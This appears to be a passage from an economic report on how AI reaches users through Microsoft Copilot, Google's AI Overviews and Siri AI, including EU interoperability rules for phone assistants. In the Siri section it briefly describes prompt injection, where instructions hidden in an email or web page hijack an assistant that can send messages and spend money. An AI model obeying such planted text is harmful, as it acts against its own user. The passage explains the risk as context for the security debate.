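Tasks can change without any effect on pay or employment. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* with unusually good data. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software development, accounting, customer support, journalism and teaching.

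Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time:

Effect = change in adopters' earnings − change in similar non-adopters' earnings

If adopters' earnings rose by 6% after chatbots arrived and comparable non-adopters' earnings also rose by 6%, the estimated effect is zero. Subtracting the non-adopters' change removes general wage growth, and comparing each group with its own past removes any lasting difference in pay between the groups.

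Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held for people who used chatbots daily, for those who reported large time savings, and in each of the 11 occupations. It also held for workplaces that encouraged chatbots, bought their own versions and trained staff to use them. These employers did not hire, dismiss or pay people differently from other employers.

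Chatbot use was more common in workplaces that promoted it. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, provided a tool and offered training, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily, and 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. About 17% of users in workplaces with such efforts did entirely new tasks because of chatbots, compared with about 8% in workplaces without them. Many of the new tasks consisted of checking AI output or fitting the tools into existing routines. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work.

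One economic outcome did change, as adopters were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, often IT support or office administration. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, though too few people moved to affect the average. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may help people do jobs for which they lack some of the expertise. But ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

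Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of young workers in the US occupations most exposed to AI had fallen sharply since 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. This makes it less likely that employers were replacing young staff with chatbots they had already introduced, though AI could still be reducing entry-level jobs across the whole market. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, or it might lose business to a competitor that uses AI. A comparison between adopters and non-adopters would miss both effects.

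There are two other reasons not to read the Danish result as proof that AI has little economic effect. The records measure workers' pay rather than their output, and an employer can keep the gain from faster work or pass it on to customers. They also end in December 2024, before coding agents and office agents were widely used. Humlum and Vestergaard compare their findings to the early dip of a productivity J-curve, when firms are still paying for training and reorganisation. A 2026 survey of firms by Yotzov and colleagues, which they cite, similarly found wide adoption but little perceived effect on employment or revenue per worker.

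### Newer evidence of larger effects

BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) suggests much bigger time savings. In its survey of 8,989 regular AI users, 52% said they saved at least eight hours a week. The share was 60% among senior leaders and 42% among white-collar staff who don't manage anyone. Eight hours is a fifth of a 40-hour week and about six times the average email saving in the Copilot experiment.

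Some of the gap must reflect progress, since the version of Copilot in the experiment could draft a reply but not carry out a long task alone. Some comes from the samples, because BCG surveyed regular users while the experiment counted everyone offered the tool. Some is probably exaggeration, since METR's programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and office workers have even less to check an estimate against. BCG is also a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI.

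If BCG's figure is right and applies to the 32% of US employees who use AI at least a few times a week, AI would free about 3% of all working hours (0.32 × 0.52 × 20%). That would matter to a national economy if people used the time well. But BCG found that more than half of non-managers did not spend it on strategic work, and that they got the least guidance on how to use it.

Computer records, which provide a check on self-reports, suggest that people fill the time they save. ActivTrak, another company that tracks work on computers, examined 443 million hours of activity by 163,638 employees from January 2023 to December 2025. TechIntelPro (2026) reports that the average workday became 2% shorter, while time spent collaborating rose by 34%, weekend work rose by over 40% and uninterrupted focus time reached a three-year low. In the Copilot experiment, by contrast, focus time increased and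 out-of-hours email fell. The experiment is better evidence of AI's effects, because ActivTrak's trends also reflect everything else that changed in those years, and busy people may adopt AI first. But the experiment covered individuals whose colleagues mostly lacked Copilot. When everyone can produce documents and messages faster, each person also receives more of them, and ActivTrak's data could reflect that effect.

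Agents could produce larger gains than chat, and their use in offices is growing quickly. On its October 2026 call, Microsoft reported that the number of tasks Copilot automates had nearly doubled since July, and that its products had handled the paperwork for 30 million medical appointments in a quarter, 70% more than a year before. Automated note-taking replaces one well-defined task that takes up much of a doctor's day, so its benefit is easier to see than that of a general assistant. Deep integration of AI into everyday work was still rare in mid-2026, according to *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026), which used ActivTrak's records of 120,620 people.

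### How Copilot routes tasks between models

Copilot ran mainly on OpenAI's models at first, so Microsoft's customers had to wait for OpenAI to improve them. It now uses a router, which is software that picks a model for each request based on expected quality, speed and cost. In January 2026 Copilot's research agent could use both OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude. By April Copilot's chat offered several models by default and chose between them automatically, and by October this automatic mode handled 90% of queries. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described routing as a competition between models for every prompt, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

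Routing lets office workers benefit from another company's better model without having to hear of it, get permission to use it or learn a new product. Microsoft can add the model to Copilot and send it suitable tasks the same day, and workers may notice only that the answers have improved. Anthropic stands to gain the most, because far fewer people have heard of Claude than of ChatGPT. According to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026), Microsoft will turn on Claude by default from 9 December 2026 for business customers in the UK, the EU and four neighbouring countries who have not already made a choice. Customers can still refuse, and some may do so over data protection, since press reports say Claude will process UK customers' data in the United States.

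A lab that reaches users this way depends on Microsoft to keep sending it requests. Nadella told investors in July that "every model is substitutable", and Microsoft is building cheaper models of its own. Microsoft said one of these gave results comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks, at much lower cost. It says it aims to match leading models within three to six months of their release. A router that weighs cost will therefore send many requests to a model some months behind the frontier. This may make no difference to someone tidying a spreadsheet, but it could matter if the router misclassifies a difficult legal or financial question as easy, because the user may never learn that a better model was available.

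How much workers benefit from Copilot also depends on whether they have a paid licence. Since November 2026 Microsoft has limited how much people without one can use Copilot Chat, with unpublished thresholds that vary during the day. Paying users get priority access to models and can have Copilot draw on all their emails, meetings and files, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*. Each Copilot answer uses computing power, so a better model can reach all 450 million seats quickly only if it is cheap to run or someone covers the cost.

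## AI answers in Google Search

In May 2024 Google began putting AI-written answers above its ordinary search results for everyone in the United States, giving them one of the widest distribution channels of any AI product. Employers had to buy Copilot and users had to seek out ChatGPT, but anyone who typed a suitable question into Google got an AI answer without asking for one.

### How AI Overviews and AI Mode work

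An AI Overview is a short answer with links to the web pages it draws on. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery explain in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) that a customised version of Google's Gemini model writes it from pages that Google's search systems retrieve, rather than only from what it learned in training. This should make invented facts less likely and the answer easier to check.

Google says it shows an AI overview when it expects one to add something to the ordinary results and is confident of the answer's quality. It limits them on sensitive, dangerous or fast-changing topics but does not publish its criteria. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got overviews for 64.7% of questions but only 9.5% of other searches. Few trending searches are questions, so the overall rate was 13.7%. People's own searches trigger overviews more often. In the United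 States, the share rose from about 18% in March 2025 (Pew Research Center) to about 40% by mid-2026 (*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, 2026).

Google launched AI Mode in the United States in May 2025. It replaces the list of results with a conversation in which people can ask follow-up questions. Since May 2026 its default model has been Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Seoworth's *Google AI Mode Passes 1 Billion Monthly Users*. Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models.

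The table shows Google's own user counts, as reported by Briefly (*Google's AI Overviews have 2B monthly users*), Mohan (*How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.*, 2026), and the marketing company Airefs.

| Date | Monthly users of AI Overviews | Monthly users of AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1.5 billion | US launch |
| July 2025 | 2 billion | 100 million in the US and India |
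| May 2026 | No new figure | Over 1 billion |
| August 2026 | Over 2.5 billion | Over 1 billion |

Google seems to count someone as a "user" of AI Overviews if it showed them at least one overview during the month. That would include people who scrolled past it, so the count measures access more than adoption. AI Mode's count is probably a better measure of adoption, since people generally have to enter a question there.

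### Effects on other websites

Many websites depend on visitors from Google, and an answer on the results page can remove the reason to visit. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 US adults, covering 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

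This comparison can't show that the summaries caused the difference, because Google does not add them at random. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol may need only a line of text, while someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website. Click rates for these two kinds of search would differ even without AI summaries. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so it probably misclassified some of them.

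A follow-up study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), adjusted for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. For short searches that weren't questions, the odds of a click were still about half as high when a summary appeared. But searches of the same length can have quite different purposes, and the researchers make no causal claim.

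Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoid this problem with an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 US desktop users in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned 396 people to see Google as usual and 374 to see it with the overviews removed and the other results moved up to fill the gap. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

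| Type of search | Outside clicks per search, overviews shown | Outside clicks per search, overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google would show an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google would not show an overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Overviews therefore reduced clicks to other websites by 38% on the searches where they appeared, and by about 19% across all searches. Clicks barely differed on searches that did not trigger an overview, which is consistent with the overviews causing the change. Clicks on Google's advertisements did not change measurably. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen revised the 38% estimate to 39.8%. A second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, also found a reduction of about 40%, according to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*.

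Both estimates are per affected search, so the loss to any one website can be much smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions. Google had not yet made overviews a default in the European countries where most readers of those versions live. After May 2024, monthly visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month. An earlier version of the study reported a loss of about 15%, which other papers still quote.

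The Wikipedia result is roughly consistent with the experiments. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If overviews appeared on 18% of those readers' searches and cut clicks by 38%, the total loss would be about 3%. Wikipedia probably lost more because people often reach it through factual questions, which trigger overviews more often. The Wikipedia result assumes that English, German and French traffic would otherwise have followed similar trends, and fairly modest departures from that assumption would make the effect statistically uncertain.

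Some websites gained from overviews, at least for a while. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) studied Reddit, where Google's rules keep communities with adult content out of the overviews. Daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, mostly in discussions of opinions and personal experience. Overviews may have sent readers to Reddit to see what other people think. AI Mode then largely eliminated the gains, perhaps because it lets readers keep asking questions on Google.

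News publishers' total traffic losses are a poor measure of the effect of AI overviews. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, but two of those three years came before overviews launched in the US. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that visits from people who went straight to news sites also fell after May 2024, which changes to search can't easily explain.

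### Google's reply

Google argues that AI overviews make searching easier, encourage people to search more and send websites better visitors. In October 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was helping the number of searches grow at its fastest annual rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If clicks per search fall by 19%, searches have to rise by about 23% to keep total clicks the same.

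Agarwal and Sen found no clear change in how often people searched. Over two weeks, people who saw overviews clicked through to outside websites about 51 times each, compared with about 60 for those who did not, so any extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks. Two weeks may be too short for people to form new habits, though, and Google's figures cover years. The experiment gives less support to the claim that overviews send websites better visitors, because people who clicked through stayed about as long with overviews as without.

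Data from the marketing company Semrush, cited by AdExchanger, seem more favourable to Google. Among search terms with overviews, the share of searches that ended without a click fell from over 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. People may have started clicking more as they got used to AI answers. But Google was also extending overviews to shopping and other commercial searches, where people need to visit a website to buy something, and that alone could have lowered the average.

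Since 31 August 2026, websites have been able to keep their content out of Google's AI features. Google says opting out does not affect a website's ranking in ordinary results. But a website that opts out may still lose visitors, because Google can write an AI overview from other sources.

### Errors at scale

Xu and colleagues split the overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and checked each one against the pages it cited. Of these claims, 4.1% conflicted with the cited page and another 7.0% had no support in the text the researchers could retrieve. An unsupported claim may still be true, and a supported claim may repeat an error from the cited page, so these figures are not rates of false statements.

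Better sources might not help much, because Xu and colleagues found that a source's quality had little to do with how faithfully the overview summarised it. They also rated the cited websites as more credible than the ordinary first-page results, but *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which used searches from 2024 and 2025, found that AI search cited fewer highly credible sources than traditional search did. The two studies used different searches and measures of credibility, and Google changed its system between them.

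Even a low error rate produces many errors when billions of people see the answers. Xu and colleagues' totals imply about 13 claims per overview. Suppose each of Google's 2.5 billion monthly users sees ten overviews a month. Pew's panel averaged 14 in March 2025, but people elsewhere may search less than Americans do. Then:

2.5 billion users × 10 overviews × 13 claims × 4.1% ≈ 13 billion contradicted claims a month

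Far fewer than 13 billion mistakes a month would mislead anyone. Many are minor, and some appear only after the reader clicks "Show more", which the researchers' software did every time. If one in a thousand misled someone about something important, that would still be 13 million cases a month. The net harm would be smaller, because some of these people would have found the same mistake, or a different one, on an ordinary website.

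Wider reach can also cancel out improvements in accuracy. Between spring 2025 and summer 2026, the number of users grew from 1.5 billion to 2.5 billion, and the share of US searches with an overview rose from 18% to 40%. If that share rose as much elsewhere and people searched as often as before, Google showed about 3.7 times as many overviews, and the error rate would have had to fall by 73% to keep the number of errors constant.

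### Whether the model or its placement set the date

Placement probably determined when these effects began. Google had offered similar AI answers since May 2023 to people who signed up to test them, and ChatGPT had been available since 2022. Traffic to English Wikipedia fell behind traffic to the other language editions only after Google made overviews the default. In the experiment, overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page. The experimental finding is weaker evidence about placement, because Google chooses the position and may put overviews lower down for searches where people would click anyway.

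AI overviews reached users mainly because Google showed them by default, and the Bing experiment had already shown the power of defaults. People in the experiment on overviews rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5, whether or not they saw overviews. They may have been no better off with the overviews, or the survey may have been too crude to detect a few seconds saved. Either way, they had little reason to seek the feature out.

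Unlike Google's AI overviews, ChatGPT was a product people had to choose. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. About 20 to 30 weeks after a household started using ChatGPT, its searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39% compared with households that had not yet started. But the share of households visiting ChatGPT in any month peaked at about 8%, while 58% of Pew's panel saw a Google overview in March 2025 alone. ChatGPT may have had a larger effect on each household that used it, but Google reached far more people sooner. That gap has since narrowed. In November 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

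Google still needed a model that was good enough. Soon after the US launch, an overview included advice to put glue on pizza, and Google restricted the searches that could trigger overviews. Because Google shows overviews only when it is confident in the answer, a better model lets it show them for more searches. Some of the rise from 18% to 40% is therefore probably due to better models, though Google could also have lowered its standards or decided to cover more topics.

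The model also had to be cheap. At 10 cents each, the 25 billion overviews a month in the example above would cost $2.5 billion, about 12% of Google's average monthly revenue from search in the third quarter of 2026. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost $25 million, or about 0.1%. Model prices probably had to fall before Google could give free answers to everyone. Capability and cost determined the earliest possible date, but by 2024 American users' access depended mainly on Google's decision to turn the feature on.

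Placement has limits even for Google. Agarwal and Sen's extension sent people to AI Mode without giving them a choice, and they rated their searches at only about 3 out of 5. Many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, and the people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left before the survey. AI Mode has nevertheless passed a billion monthly users among people who can still use ordinary search, so it may succeed better as an option than as a replacement. Google also has a financial reason to be cautious. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why* that Google's search revenue growth slowed for a second consecutive quarter in autumn 2026, partly because AI Mode brings in less advertising money.

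## AI assistants in phone operating systems

Apple controls one of the most valuable distribution channels in technology, the iPhone, but it had no assistant of its own that could compete with ChatGPT until it released Siri AI in September 2026. Siri AI uses models based on Google's Gemini. The phones and their owners were largely the same before and after the release, so Apple is a useful example of how the same channel performs with a weak model and with a better one.

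### Siri before and after Gemini

Apple announced a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence in June 2024 and released the first of them that October, including text rewriting and notification summaries. In January 2025 it suspended the summaries of news notifications because some had misreported headlines. Apple had also demonstrated a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, that could draw on people's emails and messages and act inside their apps, but it postponed that version in March 2025.

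Owning the channel did not help Apple build the assistant any faster. Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri during the delay, said Apple had rebuilt it from the ground up (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). Meanwhile, iPhone owners could install ChatGPT, and its audience kept growing.

The delay doesn't seem to have hurt phone sales much. Snell (2026), in *He admit it!*, reports that iPhone sales grew by roughly 20% year on year in each of the four quarters to September 2026, though higher prices account for some of that. Siri AI came out only 12 days before the last of those quarters ended, so it can't explain the growth. People evidently bought iPhones for other reasons, so Apple had time to wait, and the number of iPhones sold is a poor measure of demand for its AI.

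Apple and Google announced their agreement on 12 January 2026. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026), a paper by the economist Fiona Scott Morton for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, summarises press reports of the terms. According to the paper, Apple will pay Google about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model, while Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year from its search revenue. If those figures are right, Google pays Apple about 20 times as much for prominent placement of its search engine as Apple pays for Google's AI.

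That ratio suggests that access to iPhone users is worth far more to these companies than a good model, but it's a poor guide to how much each matters to society. Several companies could have sold Apple a suitable model, while only Apple can sell access to the iPhone's default settings. Search advertising is also much more profitable than answering questions with AI. Scott Morton adds that Google could offset Apple's payment by paying more for search, so the true price of the model is uncertain.

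Siri AI arrived on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, the iPhone's new operating system. It did not bring frontier capability to the iPhone. Federico Viticci, who reviews Apple's software for MacStories, judged its models far behind the best ones on benchmarks. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) could not see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple factual question. In *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, an earlier article about the test version, Viticci (2026) compared the models to those of two years before. He still expected Siri AI to be a great success and a serious threat to ChatGPT's free version, because it understood ordinary requests much better than the old Siri and could do things on the phone that no rival could.

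Cost may be one reason for the gap. Snell reports that Apple expects the cloud computing for Siri AI to reduce its profit margin, and that it gives paying iCloud+ subscribers higher daily limits on AI features that run in the cloud. Like Google with its AI overviews, Apple needs a model it can afford to run for a very large number of people who pay nothing extra.

### Reach and use since launch

Siri AI works only on the iPhone 15 Pro and newer models, because older iPhones lack the memory and processing power. Apple released it as a beta, or unfinished version, in a limited number of languages. Apple does not publish how many iPhones it sells or how many of each model are in use, so the table's estimate of the share that could run Siri AI is based on rough assumptions.

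| Year to September | iPhones sold | Share that can run Siri AI | Phones that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 230 million | 50% | 115 million |
| 2025 | 240 million | 80% | 192 million |
| 2026 | 270 million | 90% | 243 million |
| Total | 740 million | 74% | 550 million |

The share is lowest in the first year because the cheaper iPhone 15 can't run Siri AI. If 10% of the 550 million phones are no longer in use, about 495 million remain, or 33% of the 1.5 billion iPhones in use worldwide. Other reasonable assumptions could give about 25% to 40%.

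Apple has also kept Siri AI off iPhones in the European Union. The European Commission says in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) that 60% of EU users have an Android device, which leaves about 40% with iPhones. If the EU has 350 million smartphone users, about 140 million have iPhones, and perhaps 46 million of those phones are new enough to run it. Excluding them lowers the potential reach to about 450 million, or 30% of all iPhones, and the language limits lower it further.

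A software update can reach a billion phones quickly only if the phones can run the software. Apple sells enough iPhones each year to replace about 18% of those in use, but many buyers are replacing a phone that already supports Siri AI, so the share of iPhones that support it rises more slowly. If that share rises by ten points a year, it will reach half of all iPhones in about 2028. A worldwide shortage of memory chips has led Apple to raise prices, which could slow upgrades.

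There is little public data on use since the launch. In November 2026 Apple said Siri received over 2.5 billion requests a day, according to AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (2026). That total includes requests from phones that can't run Siri AI, and Apple had given the same figure before, so it can't show whether the new version increased use. Apple also told investors that it was still extending Siri AI to more customers.

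The total is close to the number of daily ChatGPT messages that *How People Use ChatGPT* reports for July 2025. But a request to set a timer counts as much as a request to explain a medical test result. A better measure of Siri AI's effect would be how many people give it tasks they used to do by hand or give to another assistant.

### What system access adds

An assistant built into the operating system can do more than an app with the same model. Suppose a driver says, "Tell Ana when my flight lands." A low-power chip listens continuously for a wake word, such as "Hey Google", and starts the assistant even if the screen is off. The assistant then has to find the flight number, perhaps in an email, look up the arrival time, open a messaging app, and send the message to the right Ana.

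An ordinary chatbot app may write a better message than the phone's built-in assistant, but a driver who wanted to text someone about a flight would have to open the app, copy in the flight details and paste the answer into a message. Few people would bother for such a small task, and it would be dangerous while driving. System access therefore leads people to use an assistant more often, including for tasks they would never take to a standalone product.

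On Android, Google reserves many of these access points for its own products. The table combines Scott Morton's account with the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), which explains the Android features in detail.

| Access point | What it lets an assistant do | Who could use it in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or navigation bar | Open on top of another app and see what is on the screen | Gemini and Google's Circle to Search |
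| Wake word on the low-power chip | Respond without the user touching the phone | Google's assistants |
| AppSearch, a store of data from the user's apps | Find a booking or an address in another app | The default assistant, and only one app can hold that role |
| App Functions | Use commands that apps provide, such as "send a message" | Gemini |
| Computer Control | Operate an app in a background window, as a person would | Gemini |
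| Gemini Nano, a small model on the phone | Answer quickly and without an internet connection | Google's services, with no guarantee of equal access for others |

App Functions and Computer Control are two ways for an assistant to operate apps. With App Functions, the app's developer supplies a list of commands, so the effect of each command is fairly predictable. Computer Control has the assistant read the screen and work out where to tap. This lets it use apps whose developers haven't supplied any commands, but it may make more mistakes.

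Apple gives Siri AI similar advantages. Viticci lists three: it is built into the device, has personal information about the user, and can find data and act in the apps people use every day. Apple also gives its own assistant the better position in the new Siri app. Mendes (2026) explains in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* that people can send a question to ChatGPT instead, but they have to press and hold the text box and choose it from a menu.

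Scott Morton argues that a rival assistant without access to phone features such as a wake word and control of other apps is unlikely to succeed, because most people carry one phone and use only the assistants that work well on it. However, ChatGPT gained over a billion weekly users without either feature. Scott Morton also worries that Google could use what it learns from users' requests to improve Gemini so much that nobody could catch up.

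But most people have used ChatGPT for answers, advice and writing, which need little access to the phone. Her argument is stronger for assistants that order food, move appointments or reply to messages. Even a more capable model can't do these tasks without the necessary permissions, so the best model may lose to an adequate one that has them. It is still uncertain whether such tasks will become a large part of what people do with AI. Viticci found in July that Siri AI could not yet be considered an agent, and he continued to use other companies' products for long tasks.

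### The dispute over Siri AI in the EU

On 8 June 2026, the day it introduced Siri AI, Apple announced that EU users would not get the assistant on iPhones and iPads. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that places duties on the largest digital platforms, known as gatekeepers. Article 6(7) of the DMA, on interoperability, requires gatekeepers to let rival services use the same operating system features as their own services, free of charge. Gatekeepers may take measures to protect the system's integrity, but only if these are strictly necessary and proportionate.

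According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), EU regulators' reading of the Digital Markets Act would require Apple to give any assistant almost unlimited access to a user's device as soon as it launched Siri AI, including the ability to read and send messages, make purchases and act in any app. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI while introducing the intermediary over 18 months, but said the Commission rejected that plan and all its other proposals.

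Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that nothing in the DMA prevented Apple from launching new products, and that Apple alone had decided to withhold Siri AI. Newsday (2026) reports his claim that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a solution that complied with the law. In his view, other assistants would not have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users during that period.

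The two accounts probably describe the same plan, in which Siri AI would have had full access from the first day and rivals would have received it gradually. The Commission is right that the DMA does not forbid the launch, but the law does attach a condition, which Apple says it could not meet safely in time. Neither side has published enough detail to show whether 18 months was a realistic engineering schedule or a convenient head start for Apple.

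A head start could have lasting effects. In the experiment on search engines, about a third of the Google users who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks chose to keep it when the payments stopped. Eighteen months as the only fully integrated assistant might therefore win Siri AI many users who would have preferred a rival. But after the Commission's refusal, Apple withheld the new features from all iPhone users in the EU. They lost a useful product without gaining a wider choice, and rivals still did not get equal access to their phones.

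Apple's security concern is reasonable. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page, and an assistant that reads them may follow them as if they came from its user. The damage is greater if the assistant can also send messages and spend money. Siri AI is exposed to such attacks too, but opening the system to many assistants means relying on many companies' defences.

Scott Morton thinks the privacy argument fails because users would be asking for this access, Apple already lets Google provide AI on iPhones, and Apple could set standards for other companies. Her second reason is the weakest because, by her own account, Apple uses Google's model for the calculations and then discards the personal data, which is different from giving another company's app access to someone's messages. Setting standards is a better answer, and a month after the dispute the Commission allowed Google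 to do something similar on Android.

### Opening Android to rival assistants

The European Commission began proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act requires of Google. On 27 April, the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android* (2026) set out draft measures to give rival assistants the access Gemini has. The final decision followed on 16 July and is legally binding, although Google can challenge it in court. This kind of proceeding cannot lead to a fine.

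The draft covered 13 features. The final decision covers 11 by the Commission's count and 12 according to Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (2026). The number fell mostly because the Commission no longer lists proactive suggestions and access to Google's own apps separately, though its explanations of other features include both. The more important changes concern when rivals get access and who decides whether they qualify.

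| | Draft, April 2026 | Final decision, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main deadline | Early 2027 for most features | 1 August 2027 |
| Several assistants with their own wake words | 2027 | 1 August 2028 |
| Access to the most sensitive features | Eligibility criteria, with no separate group of restricted features | Google may require certification for five features |
| Google's progress reports | Public versions of all reports | Public version of the final report on each feature, others on request |

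The five restricted features include searching data from other apps, using apps' commands and operating apps in the background. They are among the most dangerous features if an assistant is hijacked, and among the most valuable to a competitor. Wolters Kluwer objects that Google, or an authority it approves, will decide whether Google's competitors qualify to use them. Some criteria are hard to check from outside, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users.

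The European Commission says the criteria must be objective and treat companies equally. Both Google and independent organisations will be able to certify assistants, and each assessment must take no more than four weeks. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May. These rules limit Google's ability to delay a rival, but their effect will depend largely on how strictly the Commission checks individual refusals.

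Google opposes the decision for much the same reason Apple gave in June. Google warned that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass safety protections and risk a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Certification partly addresses this objection. But Wolters Kluwer points out that certification departs from an earlier decision about Apple, in which the Commission said a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefit from interoperability. The Commission may have concluded that an assistant able to control a whole phone is riskier than the products it had in mind then.

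Apple could fairly ask why the Commission refused it 18 months when Google got more than 12 for most features and over 24 for one. A possible reply is that Gemini was already on Android phones, so the Commission was correcting an existing advantage, while Apple wanted permission to create a new one. But the effect on rivals is similar, because Gemini will keep most of its special access until summer 2027, and several generations of models could appear before then at the recent pace of AI development.

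### The EU as a comparison group

Apple's decision to exclude the EU from Siri AI could help measure how much a distribution channel adds to AI use. From September 2026, people elsewhere could get this fairly good assistant built into a recent iPhone, while people in the EU kept the old Siri. Both groups could install ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, often with better models than Apple's. Since everyone had access to a more capable assistant, a larger rise in total AI use outside the EU would probably be due to Siri AI already being on the phone and able to work with other apps.

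A simple comparison would subtract the change in AI use in the EU from the change elsewhere. A better one would also use older iPhones as a control, since they can't run Siri AI in any country. Ireland and the UK are a natural pair because both are mainly English-speaking and only Ireland is in the EU. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

| People who use any AI assistant each week | Before iOS 27 | After iOS 27 | Change |
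|---|---|---|---|
| UK, iPhone 15 Pro or newer | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| UK, older iPhones | 30% | 34% | +4 points |
| Ireland, iPhone 15 Pro or newer | 38% | 43% | +5 points |
| Ireland, older iPhones | 29% | 32% | +3 points |

Effect = (10 − 4) − (5 − 3) = 4 percentage points

The first bracket removes anything that affected all iPhone owners in the UK, such as an advertising campaign by OpenAI. The second removes the general tendency of people with newer phones to take up AI faster. The remainder is the effect of Siri AI, provided that the gap between newer and older phones would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. Researchers could check this assumption by seeing whether the two gaps moved together in the months before September.

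A study of how phone assistants affect AI use would need to count use of all assistants. If Siri requests rose but ChatGPT use fell by the same amount, Apple would have gained users without increasing the overall use of AI. A good study would also measure results, such as how long people take to arrange a trip or answer their messages.

Phone purchases are a serious confounder. Apple launched the iPhone 18 Pro and the iPhone Duo around the same time as Siri AI, according to its quarterly results (Apple, 2026). Someone in the UK who is keen on AI might buy a new iPhone to get Siri AI, while a similar person in Ireland has less reason to. That would make Siri AI look more effective than it is. Researchers could avoid this by grouping people by the phone they owned before Apple's announcement in June.

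Apple does offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. Irish iPhone owners who use it on a Mac would make the difference between the UK and Ireland look smaller. AI use on Macs could serve as a check, though. If it also rose faster in the UK than in Ireland, something other than the exclusion would probably be responsible.

Other differences are harder to remove. Siri AI is reaching users gradually, so a study of everyone with a suitable phone would include people who don't have it yet and underestimate its effect on those who do. EU rules also affect other AI products, including assistants on WhatsApp, and companies may release new features later in the EU. The dispute may have led some Europeans to try another assistant. Comparing several pairs of countries that share a language, such as Switzerland with Germany or France, would show whether the result depends on events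 in one place.

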